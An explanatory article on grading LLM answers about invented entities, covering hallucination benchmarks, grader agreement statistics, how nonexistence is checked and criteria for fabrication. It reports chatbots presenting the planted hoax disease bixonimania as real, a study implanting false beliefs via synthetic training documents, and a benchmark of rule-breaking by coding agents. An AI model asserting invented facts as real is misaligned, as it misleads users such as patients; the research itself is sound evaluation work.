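# Grading Model Answers About Nonexistent Entities as Hallucinations

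## How questions about nonexistent things test a model

A large language model learns from a very large body of writing and produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its output can contain false or invented statements that read as fluently as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination. One way to measure it is to ask a model about something that does not exist, such as a film festival that nobody ever held. The festival has no founding date, so if the answer gives one, the model made it up.

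Here, a nonexistent entity is a named person, place, work, species, event or concept that someone invented for a test and that has no counterpart in the world. Sherlock Holmes counts as a fictional entity instead. He never lived, but the stories about him exist, so a model can make true statements about him. A fabrication is an answer that presents invented information about a nonexistent entity as fact. An abstention is an answer that declines, expresses lack of knowledge, doubts that the thing exists or asks what the user means. Testers hope for abstentions.

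### The format of the test

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hallucination tests, includes a task that asks models about nonexistent things. Some of the names mix words from the names of real species or medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", a made-up animal. Language models came up with the others, such as Storyhouse, a supposed bookstore in Hong Kong. The tested models answer in their own words, and the task measures their false acceptance rate, which is the share of answers that treat the nonexistent entity as real. Across 13 models, the average rate ranged from 6.88% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86.36% for Mistral-7B.

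In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger set. They recombined pieces of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones and threw out any that appeared in a large collection of text. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model does not abstain.

The wording of a question can strongly affect how often a model hallucinates. "When was X established?" presupposes that X exists, while "Does X exist?" does not. Jung and Gonen tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting on a subset of 1,200 invented events, works and places. Its hallucination rate was 4.68% when they asked whether the thing existed and 56.18% when they asked for a date. A model can apparently deny that something exists in reply to one question and give a date for it in reply to another.

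Models also differ widely. On date questions about 920 invented festivals, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 0.22%, or about two festivals, and Gemma 3 12B had a rate of 97.17%. Both are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't describe the largest current systems. Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots that search the web before answering often abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. The test mostly measures how a model answers from memory.

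### Doing without an answer key

A grader can judge an answer about the Storyhouse bookstore without an answer key and without checking each claim against sources. For an ordinary factual question, the grader needs to know the right answer. For another of their tasks, Bang and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia passages and then write the answer to each. When they checked a subset, 97.2% of the answers were correct. If that holds for the whole set, about 140 questions have a wrong key, and a model that answers one of them correctly may get marked down for it. Bang and colleagues use claim-level grading for long answers. One model splits the answer into separate statements, a search step finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each, and a model decides whether the passages support it.

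Even a correct answer key can lead to wrong grades, because answers often contain more than the key does. Suppose the key to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is "William Shakespeare" and the model adds that he wrote it around 1600, which is true but isn't in the key. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers to ordinary questions that a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness. They first told a language model, GPT-5.4, to grade answers by whether the key supported them. The human had found 147 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B correct, and GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of those as hallucinated. When they changed the instruction to count only contradictions and false specific claims as hallucinations, that number fell to 40, but GPT-5.4 now passed 17 answers that the human had marked as hallucinated.

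This particular problem doesn't arise with a nonexistent entity. There are no true details about the Storyhouse bookstore for a key to leave out, so a statement the key doesn't support is false, at least if it is about the bookstore itself.

Questions about invented names also avoid a dispute over how to define hallucination. Bang and colleagues define it as inconsistency with a model's training data or with the text a user supplies, and treat factual error as a separate failing. In their example, a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date after the Paris games of 2024, but they don't count it as a hallucination, while people who define hallucination as factual error would. Both groups should agree about an invented name, since neither the world nor (if the name is really new) the training data contains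 anything about it.

So the test should be easier to grade, and some direct evidence supports this. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about 3,000 made-up subjects, such as "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?", and had a language model label each answer as a refusal or a hallucination. Human labels matched the grader's labels on all of a random sample of 200 answers. On 120 answers about real entities, where the grader had an answer key, they matched only 83.3% of the time.

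That comparison somewhat favors the invented names, because the grader had two labels to choose from in the first case and three in the second, and the second sample deliberately included questions whose answers are ambiguous or change over time. More importantly, Lu and colleagues had told the models to answer with a single short phrase, and it is usually clear whether a short phrase contains a name.

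*HalluLens* gives no sign that free-form answers about nonexistent entities are easier to grade than short answers checked against a key. Its grading model agreed with human assessments on 94.77% of the free-form answers. On the short questions with a key, it was right 96.67% of the time about whether the model had abstained and 95.56% of the time about whether the answer was correct. These checks covered different tasks, so the small differences mean little. An invented name saves the tester from building a key and from the errors in it, but a person or model still has to interpret each answer.

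Bang and colleagues concede that this judgment "can be difficult", even though they count any information about a nonexistent entity as a hallucination. They quote a Claude model's answer about an invented plant, "Koponeniella brandegeei". The answer describes a flowering plant native to Mexico and adds that this is about all the model can confidently provide. The caution seems to be about further details, not about whether the plant exists. Answers that count as abstentions can also contain hallucinations. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found that 11 (17.2%) contained hallucinated information about related things.

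### One question and six answers

One of the invented names in *PHANTOMBENCH* is the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival. The name is plausible because Melbourne has a well-known international film festival, which marked its 70th anniversary in 2022 according to Screen Australia's *Melbourne International Film Festival*, and a Melbourne Short Film Festival, which dates from 2018 according to ScreenHub's *Melbourne Short Film Festival*. This example uses six possible answers to the question "When was the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival founded?", which presupposes that the festival exists. The answers were made up for illustration, and no model produced them.

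- (A) "I have no record of a festival by that name."
- (B) "It was founded in 1998 by two film students."
- (C) "I'm not certain, but it was founded in 1998."
- (D) "You may mean the Melbourne International Film Festival."
- (E) "No founding date is recorded for this festival."
- (F) "I don't know of it. It began in 1998 as a student event."

A is an abstention and B is a fabrication, and sensible graders would almost certainly agree on both. The other four are harder to grade. C hedges and then gives a date anyway. D names a real festival and contains nothing false about the invented one. E reads as though the festival exists and only its date is missing. F begins much like A and ends much like B. Whether each of these four counts as a hallucination depends on the study's grading rule. An instruction to reply in a single short phrase leaves little room for such answers, which may explain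 much of the perfect agreement that Lu and colleagues found.

Researchers use three kinds of grader to label a model's answers. A phrase list is a set of fixed strings, such as "I don't know", that a program looks for in the answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects a model, detects refusals largely this way. A human annotator reads the answer and applies a written rule. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label another model's answers.

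### False alarms and misses

Any of these graders can make two kinds of error. If we treat fabrication as the thing to detect, a false alarm occurs when the grader labels a proper abstention, such as A, as a fabrication, and a miss occurs when it labels a fabrication, such as B, as an abstention.

The false alarm rate is the share of proper abstentions that the grader labels as fabrications, and the miss rate is the share of fabrications that it fails to label as fabrications. A grader that labels every answer a fabrication has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%.

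Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, so a reader has to check which label counts as positive. Valjakka and colleagues treat hallucination as the positive label, so their false positives correspond to false alarms. The judge in *PHANTOMBENCH* returns true if the answer is an abstention and false otherwise, so an incorrect "true" is a miss.

### Cohen's kappa

To find out how far to trust a grader, researchers usually have a second one label the same answers and then count how often the two agree. The raw percentage can mislead. If nearly all the answers are abstentions, two graders who hand out labels at random, but both mostly choose "abstention", will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

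kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the graders agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two graders label 100 answers. Each calls 10 of them fabrications, and they coincide on 5.

| | Second grader: fabrication | Second grader: abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
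| First grader: fabrication | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First grader: abstention | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 5 + 85 = 90 answers, or 90%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Both would choose "fabrication" on 10% × 10% = 1% of answers and "abstention" on 90% × 90% = 81%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

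*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a widely used scale from Landis and Koch, on which kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) is stricter, giving 0.60 as a customary minimum for strong agreement and noting that many texts recommend 0.80. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two human annotators reached 0.808 on 300 answers to ordinary questions. So two graders can agree on 90% of answers and still have a kappa that many researchers would not accept. In this case the low kappa reflects real disagreement, because for every answer that both graders call a fabrication, there are two that only one of them does.

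But kappa also depends on how common fabrications are. If the same two graders each call 50 of the 100 answers fabrications and 45 of those answers are the same, they still agree on 90% of answers, but chance agreement is now 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each grader calls only one answer a fabrication, and they choose different answers, they agree on 98 of the 100 but kappa is about −0.01. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding programs, one LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others, largely because those two were so rare.

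Tests with invented names are prone to the kappa paradox because one model fabricates dates for two festivals in 920 and another for nearly all of them. A grader that reads answers equally well throughout could have a respectable kappa on a model in the middle of that range and a very low one on a model at either end. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for this reason, which seems a sensible minimum.

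Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader errs more by wrongly flagging answers or by missing hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues compared two automatic graders with their human annotator on the same 300 Mistral-7B answers to ordinary questions and got almost identical kappas, 0.389 and 0.385. The first grader, an LLM judge, wrongly flagged 72 answers and missed 19 hallucinations. The second, a measure of word overlap with the answer key, wrongly flagged 12 and missed 81.

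The other is whether either grader is right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to agreement statistics in general because they measure consistency between two sources of labels, while someone choosing a judge wants accuracy. With invented names, we know the entity doesn't exist, but a person usually still has to decide the correct label for an answer. If two phrase lists both count "I don't know" as an abstention, they will always give answer F the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

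## Establishing that an entity does not exist

If a model says that the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival "was founded in 1998", a grader who marks this as a fabrication assumes that the festival does not exist. If a small festival by that name does exist, the date may be correct, and the grader may have counted a correct answer as a hallucination. Test builders cannot check every festival in the world, so they look a name up in a database, a search engine or a large collection of text, and treat it as invented if they find nothing.

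The name should also be missing from the model's training data. Bang and colleagues wanted to see how models respond to questions that go beyond what they learned in training. They chose things that don't exist because developers train their models on different text, so a real subject that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to another. But whether something exists doesn't determine whether it is in the data. A hoax that newspapers have covered probably is, and a real corner shop with no website probably isn't.

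### Invented, fictional, obscure and misspelled names

A name that a model has trouble with may belong to any of four groups, and a good answer looks different for each.

| Kind of name | Example | What a good answer can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | tavoxidine, which sounds like a drug | No facts about it, because there are none |
| Known fictional | the Millennium Falcon | Facts from the *Star Wars* films |
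| Real but obscure | *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar | Facts about the rodent, or an admission of ignorance |
| Near-misspelling | the "Melborne International Film Festival" | Facts about the real festival, ideally with the spelling corrected |

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, separate the first two groups explicitly. They test whether a method of training models to believe invented facts also distorts the models' beliefs about other things. They use real entities such as penicillin, fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up ones such as tavoxidine. They give the model a prompt like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare how likely it is to continue with "real" or "fictional".

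The Millennium Falcon and tavoxidine can both correctly be called fictional, but a test for fabrication has to distinguish between them. If a study listed the Falcon as nonexistent and counted any information about listed entities as hallucination, it would penalize models for accurately describing the ship from *Star Wars*.

Real but obscure names are harder to separate from invented ones because models react similarly to both. Jung and Gonen compared invented names with rare real ones, which had no more than 15 matches in a huge collection of text, and common real ones, which had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare names, but only 0.322 with those for common names. Jung and Gonen take this as a reason to use invented names as a stand-in for rare ones. It also means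 that a tester can't infer from a model's reluctance to answer that a name is invented.

When a name is slightly misspelled, the exact name doesn't exist but the thing the user has in mind does. If a question about a festival spells "Melbourne" as "Melborne", a model that gives the real festival's founding date has probably done what the user wanted. However, many test names are made from pieces of real ones, and there is no clear line between a garbled real name and a new one.

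### Swapping parts of names and asking models for new ones

Bang and colleagues created made-up names for animals, plants and bacteria using the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), an open database with over 145,000 records of living things. A species name normally has two words, one for the genus and one for the species within it. The researchers mixed or swapped words between names and checked that the result wasn't in the database. They did the same for medicines, using a list of about 250,000 products. This gave 8,000 names, 2,000 in each of the four groups. They considered a further internet search unnecessary.

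The check takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it only shows that a name is missing from that one list. ITIS covers a small part of the roughly two million species that biologists have described. Biologists also reuse descriptive words such as "lusitanica" (Portuguese), which appears in the names of many unrelated plants and animals. A swap could therefore recreate the name of a real species that ITIS doesn't list. Medicine names pose a similar problem because companies sell the same drug under different names in different countries and keep introducing new brands.

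Even when a swap produces a name for something that doesn't exist, parts of the name are still real. In "Penapis lusitanica", for example, *Penapis* is a real genus of bees. An answer that states this is correct about the genus, and is wrong only if it goes on to describe the species.

Bang and colleagues had no master list of businesses, events or products to draw on, so they asked language models to brainstorm names. The prompts combined types of business with cities, and types of event with countries. They used Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, which come from different companies. Two models proposed names and the third combined the proposals, with the models taking turns in these roles.

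They rotated the models because a model often detects that names it generated are made up, so a test built by one model alone could give that model an unfair advantage. Mistral Nemo accepted as real 74.62% of the names it had generated, a lower share than for names from the other two models. Finally, they looked up each name with Brave Search and kept it only if the search didn't find it. Three runs each produced 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 product brands, for a total of 1,950 names.

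A search engine covers far more than a species database, but it can still miss a real business. A bookshop in Hong Kong may use only a Chinese name on its sign, or its only online presence may be a social network page that the search engine doesn't index. A café with the searched name may also open the week after the check. The search has to include the entity's type and place as well as its name. Storyhouse is a real theatre and library in Chester, England, but there is no bookstore in Hong Kong with that name.

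A strict search will also tend to remove the most natural names, because a natural name for a café, for example, is more likely to belong to a real café somewhere. The odder names that remain may be easier for a model to recognize as invented.

### Recombining names and searching a corpus

Jung and Gonen needed far more names, so they automated both steps. They distinguish terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", from entities, such as a particular conference or battle.

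The invented terms were made from real ones collected from medicine, science and law. A program cut words at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the start of one to the end of another, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half of the words in a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry".

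The program made entities by finding sequences of two or three words that recur within a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and completing them with rarer words from the same category. For example, it combined "Battle for" and "Wagner" into "Battle for Wagner". Most of the source names came from about 300,000 events in Wikidata, a public database. The benchmark covers events, places and creative works, and excludes names that probably referred to people, to avoid privacy problems.

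They then searched for every candidate in Dolma v1.7, a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books, encyclopedias and computer code. The search tool is case-sensitive, so they searched for each name in four forms: as generated, in all capitals, in all lower case and with each word capitalized. If any form appeared even once, they discarded the name.

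Over 60,000 names survived. The paper gives a total of 62,411, but its counts of 36,901 terms and 25,890 entities don't add up to that. The 25,890 is probably an error, because the paper's entity categories sum to 25,510, which does fit the total.

A real thing can easily fail an exact-match test. One of the surviving names, from the category of natural disasters, is "Ava Tropical depression". A text collection could mention Cyclone Ava, which struck Madagascar in January 2018, thousands of times without once using that exact phrase. If a model replies that Ava hit Madagascar in 2018, it seems fairer to treat the reply as a sensible reading of a garbled name than as a hallucination about an invented storm, even though the storm is labeled nonexistent.

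"Battle for Wagner" has the same problem. Union troops attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina twice in July 1863, during the American Civil War, and someone who asks about the battle for Wagner could well mean one of those attacks.

Technical terms can also describe something real without being its usual name. The benchmark lists "levamisole dermatitis" as a nonexistent medical term, but dermatitis means inflammation of the skin, and doctors have documented skin reactions to the drug levamisole. The phrase may be new, but a model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug hasn't invented a disease.

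An exact search can miss an entity if the corpus hyphenates, accents or pluralizes its name differently, or gives the name in another language. For example, a local election in Portugal may appear in the corpus only in Portuguese.

Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of the names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for specificity, meaning how far a name picks out something definite. The raters didn't judge whether the things existed. Invented entities averaged 2.64 for specificity, against 3.62 for rare real ones. A vague name is more likely to fit something real, which makes the label "nonexistent" less reliable. One entry, "Delta Air train crash", reads more like a loose description than the name of one event.

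Another limit, which Jung and Gonen acknowledge, is that the search can miss real things. Dolma v1.7 contains text up to 2023, so the search can't find a festival founded in 2024, and other real things may be missing from the corpus too. They suggest that people who need fewer names could check them with a web search.

OLMo-7B was trained on Dolma v1.7, so searching that corpus is close to an ideal check of its training data. A name with no match there was almost certainly absent from that data. For the other models tested, Dolma only approximates the training data, which outsiders mostly can't inspect.

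A few wrong labels matter more for a model that rarely hallucinates. Llama 3.1 8B's tiny hallucination rate on date questions comes from about two festivals. If those festivals were real and the dates it gave were correct, its true rate would be zero. The same two labeling errors would barely change the rate for Gemma 3 12B, which failed to abstain on nearly all of the festivals.

Mistaking a made-up entity for a real one does much less harm than the reverse. In 1969 an Austrian entomological journal published a description of *Ctenophthalmus nepalensis*, a flea from Nepal that a pseudonymous author had made up as a hoax. A tester who searched the scientific literature would find the description and reject the name, believing the flea was real. The tester would lose a usable name, but no model would be graded wrongly as a result.

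### Bixonimania

Names like that flea's show that an invented thing can acquire a written record, which makes its nonexistence harder to establish. The best-known recent case is bixonimania, a supposed eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up with her team. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how internet text ends up in a chatbot's answers.

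In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers not yet peer reviewed) about bixonimania, supposedly a condition in which blue light from screens causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids. The team left many clues that the work was a joke. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", his university did not exist, the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was made up.

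Chatbots soon described bixonimania, the invented disease, as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Chris Stokel-Walker for *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid discoloration from blue light.

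Some of these answers are better evidence than others that the planted pages reached the chatbots. Copilot's sentence would fit almost any unfamiliar disease, and a model could have produced it from the name alone. Gemini's mention of blue light matches the planted story, which makes coincidence less likely, unless the question had already mentioned it. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the user gave only symptoms, because a model is unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by chance. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that chatbots first suggested common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

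It is less clear how the pages reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the first blog post dates from mid-March 2024, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. The chatbots that answered in April therefore probably found the pages by searching the web, though training may explain some of the later answers.

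A paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, and the preprint server has taken down both preprints.

### Is repeating a planted source a fabrication?

Gemini's false claim about blue light apparently isn't a hallucination under the definition that Bang and colleagues use. They don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the answer is false. Gemini therefore didn't hallucinate if the claim came from preprints in its training data. The same would hold if it found the claim through a search, because the answer would then agree with the retrieved text.

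That verdict seems too generous here. One of the preprints also stated that the whole paper was made up, so a model that cites it as evidence for a real disease has ignored part of its source. A rule that accepts a claim if *any* part of the data supports it can't account for this.

The patient who asked about sore eyes gets the same bad advice whether the model invented the disease or repeated a fake preprint. Still, there is good reason to separate the two, because developers have to fix them differently. A model that invents diseases has to get better at recognizing when it lacks information, while one that repeats a fake preprint needs better sources or a better way to judge them.

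A grader who sees only the answer usually can't tell whether a claim about bixonimania came from the planted pages or the model made it up. To find out, someone would have to compare the answer with those pages. The claim that blue light causes bixonimania may come from them, but a detail that appears in none of them is probably made up.

Bixonimania still isn't a disease, but it is now a famous hoax with its own Wikipedia page. This makes it more like Sherlock Holmes than tavoxidine, because a model can give true information about it. For example, "Researchers in Sweden invented it in 2024 to test chatbots" is true and informative, but a test that lists bixonimania as a nonexistent disease and counts any information about it as a hallucination would mark that answer wrong.

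Nutter and colleagues studied the same process in a more controlled way by training models on synthetic documents that describe invented companies and other things as real. Before training, Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, gave these things an average probability of 25.1% of being real, and after training it gave them 95.1%. For Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, the average rose from 38.5% to 94.8%.

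The training also affected names that weren't in the documents. Qwen3-14B's estimated probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. Before training, its average estimate for real entities was 87.4 percentage points higher than for unrelated made-up ones, and afterwards the gap was only 31.4 points. Nutter and colleagues also trained an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and transferred the changes to the finished model. With this method, the planted beliefs were just as strong, but the gap was still 69.7 points.

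The experiment shows that invented text in the training data can change how a model answers questions about invented names in general, so using an unfamiliar name doesn't guarantee an uncontaminated test. But these models were trained on a concentrated set of documents that portrayed an alternative reality, which is very different from a few hoax pages among trillions of words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bixonimania made any chatbot more likely to accept false claims about other diseases.

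### When publication spoils a test

Publishing a test puts its invented names on the internet. "Penapis lusitanica", the Storyhouse bookstore in Hong Kong and the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival all appear in research papers that say they don't exist. A model trained on those papers may correctly deny that the festival exists because it has read about the test. Its score would improve, but it might be no better at handling other invented names. A list of the names without the explanation could instead teach a model that they are real.

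Bang and colleagues deal with this by generating new names for each evaluation. When they repeated their evaluation with three different sets of names, the models ranked consistently, so using new names doesn't seem to affect how the models compare. Jung and Gonen plan to release their name-generating program, partly so that others can replace names that later appear in training data.

However, each new set of names has to go through the existence check, and two studies that use different sets don't ask models the same questions. A fixed list avoids both problems but becomes less reliable with age. For example, "Airsicol" is an invented medicine in Jung and Gonen's benchmark, but a drug company could start using the name. FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Bang and colleagues discuss, includes many facts that change over time, and its maintainers update the answers weekly. A list of nonexistent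 names would need similar checks, at least occasionally.

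## What counts as a fabricated answer

Even when a tester is sure that the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival doesn't exist, the grader needs a rule for deciding which answers about it are hallucinations. "No founding date is recorded for this festival" contains no date or other detail, but a user who reads it will probably think the festival exists. Rules differ on whether this answer is a hallucination or a proper abstention.

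### Three criteria

Bang and colleagues use a belief criterion, which counts an answer as a hallucination if it treats the entity as real. Their grader decides whether the tested model "believes" that a species or medicine exists, but it only has the text of the answer, so in practice it judges what the text implies.

The best argument for this criterion is that an answer that treats an invented thing as real can mislead people even when it contains no details. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a user asks about an invented medicine, "Trixide-H Tablet". The model offers to provide general information about the tablet and advises the user to consult a doctor or pharmacist. The answer states no facts about the drug to check, but a patient would conclude that the drug exists, and the example is labeled as a case of the model believing in it. The criterion also relies only on the entity's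 nonexistence, which the tester has already tried to establish.

Jung and Gonen instead use an abstention criterion, under which a model passes if it declines to answer or shows enough doubt. It can do this by expressing uncertainty, saying that it lacks knowledge, pointing out a problem with the question, asking for context or answering a revised question. It fails if it gives information about the entity as if it exists, unless it adds sufficient caveats.

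In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for giving models credit for expressing doubt. They define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. They regard a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis that the user can check. Their reason is that models are bad at telling their own correct answers from their wrong ones. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has confidence scores that match its accuracy well on average. To cut its errors to 5% by not answering when unsure, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it could hedge, it could give users those answers with a warning.

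This argument is weaker for invented names. A hedged guess about an obscure real festival may be right and so help the user, but no guess about the founding date of Melbourne Screams, an invented festival, can be right. However, models often fail to distinguish invented festivals from obscure real ones, and Jung and Gonen intend invented names partly as a stand-in for rare real ones. If the test serves that purpose, penalizing every hedged guess would also penalize a habit that helps users with real names.

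A claim criterion asks whether any specific statement in the answer is false or unsupported. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give a formal version. Let x be the input, y the answer and C(y) the set of separate claims that y expresses. A function T labels each claim true, false or unknown by comparing it with a reference world, which could be a document, a database or the facts about the real world. A conflict policy settles which source wins when two disagree. Then:

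y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

This criterion can catch a false statement anywhere in an answer, including one about a real festival that the model mentions in passing. Testers must also state what they are checking answers against. The main difficulty is deciding how to split an answer into claims, which Liu and colleagues leave to the test designer.

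Philosophers have also disagreed about whether statements about nonexistent things are false. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" is false because it asserts, among other things, that there is a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence only presupposes a king, and that without one it is neither true nor false.

Liu and colleagues give an example about Freedonia, a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. They label the claim that its capital is Freedstadt false, but the claim that it has two million people unknown. Since their definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, an answer that gave only the population would not be one. That may be defensible for a country in a film, which could have a population within the story. But Melbourne Screams has no story in which its visitor numbers could be true, so a grader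 should count any unsupported detail about it as a fabrication.

### Hallucination and factual error

Bang and colleagues treat factual error separately from hallucination, which they divide into two types. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one is inconsistent with the input. An answer can be wrong without being a hallucination, as in their Tokyo example, and a hallucination can be factually correct. Suppose a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", Bang and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

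The distinction between hallucination and factual error mostly disappears for invented names. But the user's question is also part of the input, and asking when an invented festival was founded presupposes that the festival exists. If an answer had to be faithful to that assumption, a model that correctly denied the festival's existence would be hallucinating.

Bang and colleagues avoid that result by treating their test of invented names as a test of extrinsic hallucination, which depends on the training data. To avoid it, Liu and colleagues would need a conflict policy in which facts about the world override the question. Their Freedonia example has a similar policy. The user claims that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York, but a retrieved document describes it as fictional, and the document takes priority.

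The distinction between factual errors and hallucinations also matters when an answer mentions something real. Suppose a model replies that the user may mean the Melbourne International Film Festival, then names as its director someone who left after the model's training data ended. This is a factual error but not a hallucination as Bang and colleagues define it. A grader who checks individual claims has to know which kind of mistake to count.

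### The six answers under each criterion

The table applies the three criteria to the six possible answers about the festival's founding date.

| Answer | Belief criterion | Abstention criterion | Claim criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I have no record of a festival by that name." | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B: "It was founded in 1998 by two film students." | Fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication |
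| C: "I'm not certain, but it was founded in 1998." | Fabrication | Depends on how much doubt is enough | Fabrication, unless the hedge counts as part of the claim |
| D: "You may mean the Melbourne International Film Festival." | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| E: "No founding date is recorded for this festival." | Fabrication | Depends on which rule the grader uses | Acceptable, unless presuppositions count as claims |
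| F: "I don't know of it. It began in 1998 as a student event." | Fabrication | Probably a fabrication | Fabrication |

D causes less trouble than one might expect, because it contains nothing false about either festival.

C is a fabrication under the belief criterion because it expresses doubt about the date but not about the festival. Under the abstention criterion, the result depends on whether "I'm not certain" expresses enough doubt, and Jung and Gonen don't specify how much is enough. Yona and colleagues would want to know whether the hedge reflects the model's actual uncertainty, which they define by how likely the model is to give conflicting answers. If the model were asked the question twenty times and gave many different years, the hedge would reflect real uncertainty, but if it answered 1998 every time, the hedge would not. A grader who sees only one answer can't tell these cases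 apart.

The claim criterion is also hard to apply to hedged answers. Liu and colleagues want graders to separate "X is true" from "X is likely true", and their definition covers the second kind of claim only if it is precise enough to be falsified, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". C hedges and then states the date flatly, so it seems natural to count the date as a false claim. But "It may have been founded in 1998" would probably not count, even though it still treats the festival as real.

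E is literally true, since nobody has recorded a founding date for a festival that doesn't exist. A grader who checks only explicit statements will find nothing wrong with it. But E presupposes that the festival exists, which is false. Liu and colleagues don't settle whether this counts. Their formula covers the claims an answer expresses, but elsewhere they write about the claims an answer implies, which would include the festival's existence.

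F's second sentence gives two details without any caveat, so a careful grader should fail F under all three criteria. But a grader who gives too much weight to F's opening words could pass it under the abstention criterion.

### Six categories of answer

To look more closely at how models abstain, Jung and Gonen also sort answers into six categories. They count the first five as abstentions.

| Category | What the answer does | Abstention? |
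|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Expresses doubt or lack of knowledge, for example by saying it can't confirm that the thing exists | Yes |
| Alternative | Assumes a typo or a mix-up and gives information about something similar | Yes |
| Request for context | Asks for more detail, since the name might mean something in a particular setting | Yes |
| Decomposition | Breaks the name into parts and guesses a meaning | Yes |
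| Presumed existence | Doesn't give the requested detail but responds as if the thing exists | Yes |
| Direct answer | Gives specific information as if the thing exists | No |

E falls under presumed existence, so this scheme counts it as an abstention. Their main rule, however, has only two labels, and under it an answer does not count as an abstention if it gives information about the thing as if it exists, without sufficient caveats. E expresses no doubt about the festival.

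One could defend E on the grounds that it gives hardly any information, but that defense doesn't work for every presumed-existence answer. Jung and Gonen's example of the category begins by saying that the thing "is not something that was released at a certain point, but". An answer that starts like this presumably goes on to describe the thing, which is what the two-label rule is meant to catch. They also write in their introduction that providing any information about a nonexistent concept is hallucination "by definition". Presumed existence is hard to reconcile with that statement, and so is decomposition if the guess counts as information.

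The presumed-existence category makes more sense for real things. If someone asks when nuclear chemistry was released, a good answer is that it is a field of science and has no release date. Jung and Gonen used the scheme to compare invented names with rare and common real ones. Models presumed existence noticeably more often when they abstained on common names, and they were right to, because those things exist.

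The published hallucination rates come from the two-label rule, so the conflict between the two schemes doesn't change them directly. But it does leave some doubt about how the grader labeled answers like E. It may have failed them for treating an invented thing as real, or passed them because they didn't give the requested detail.

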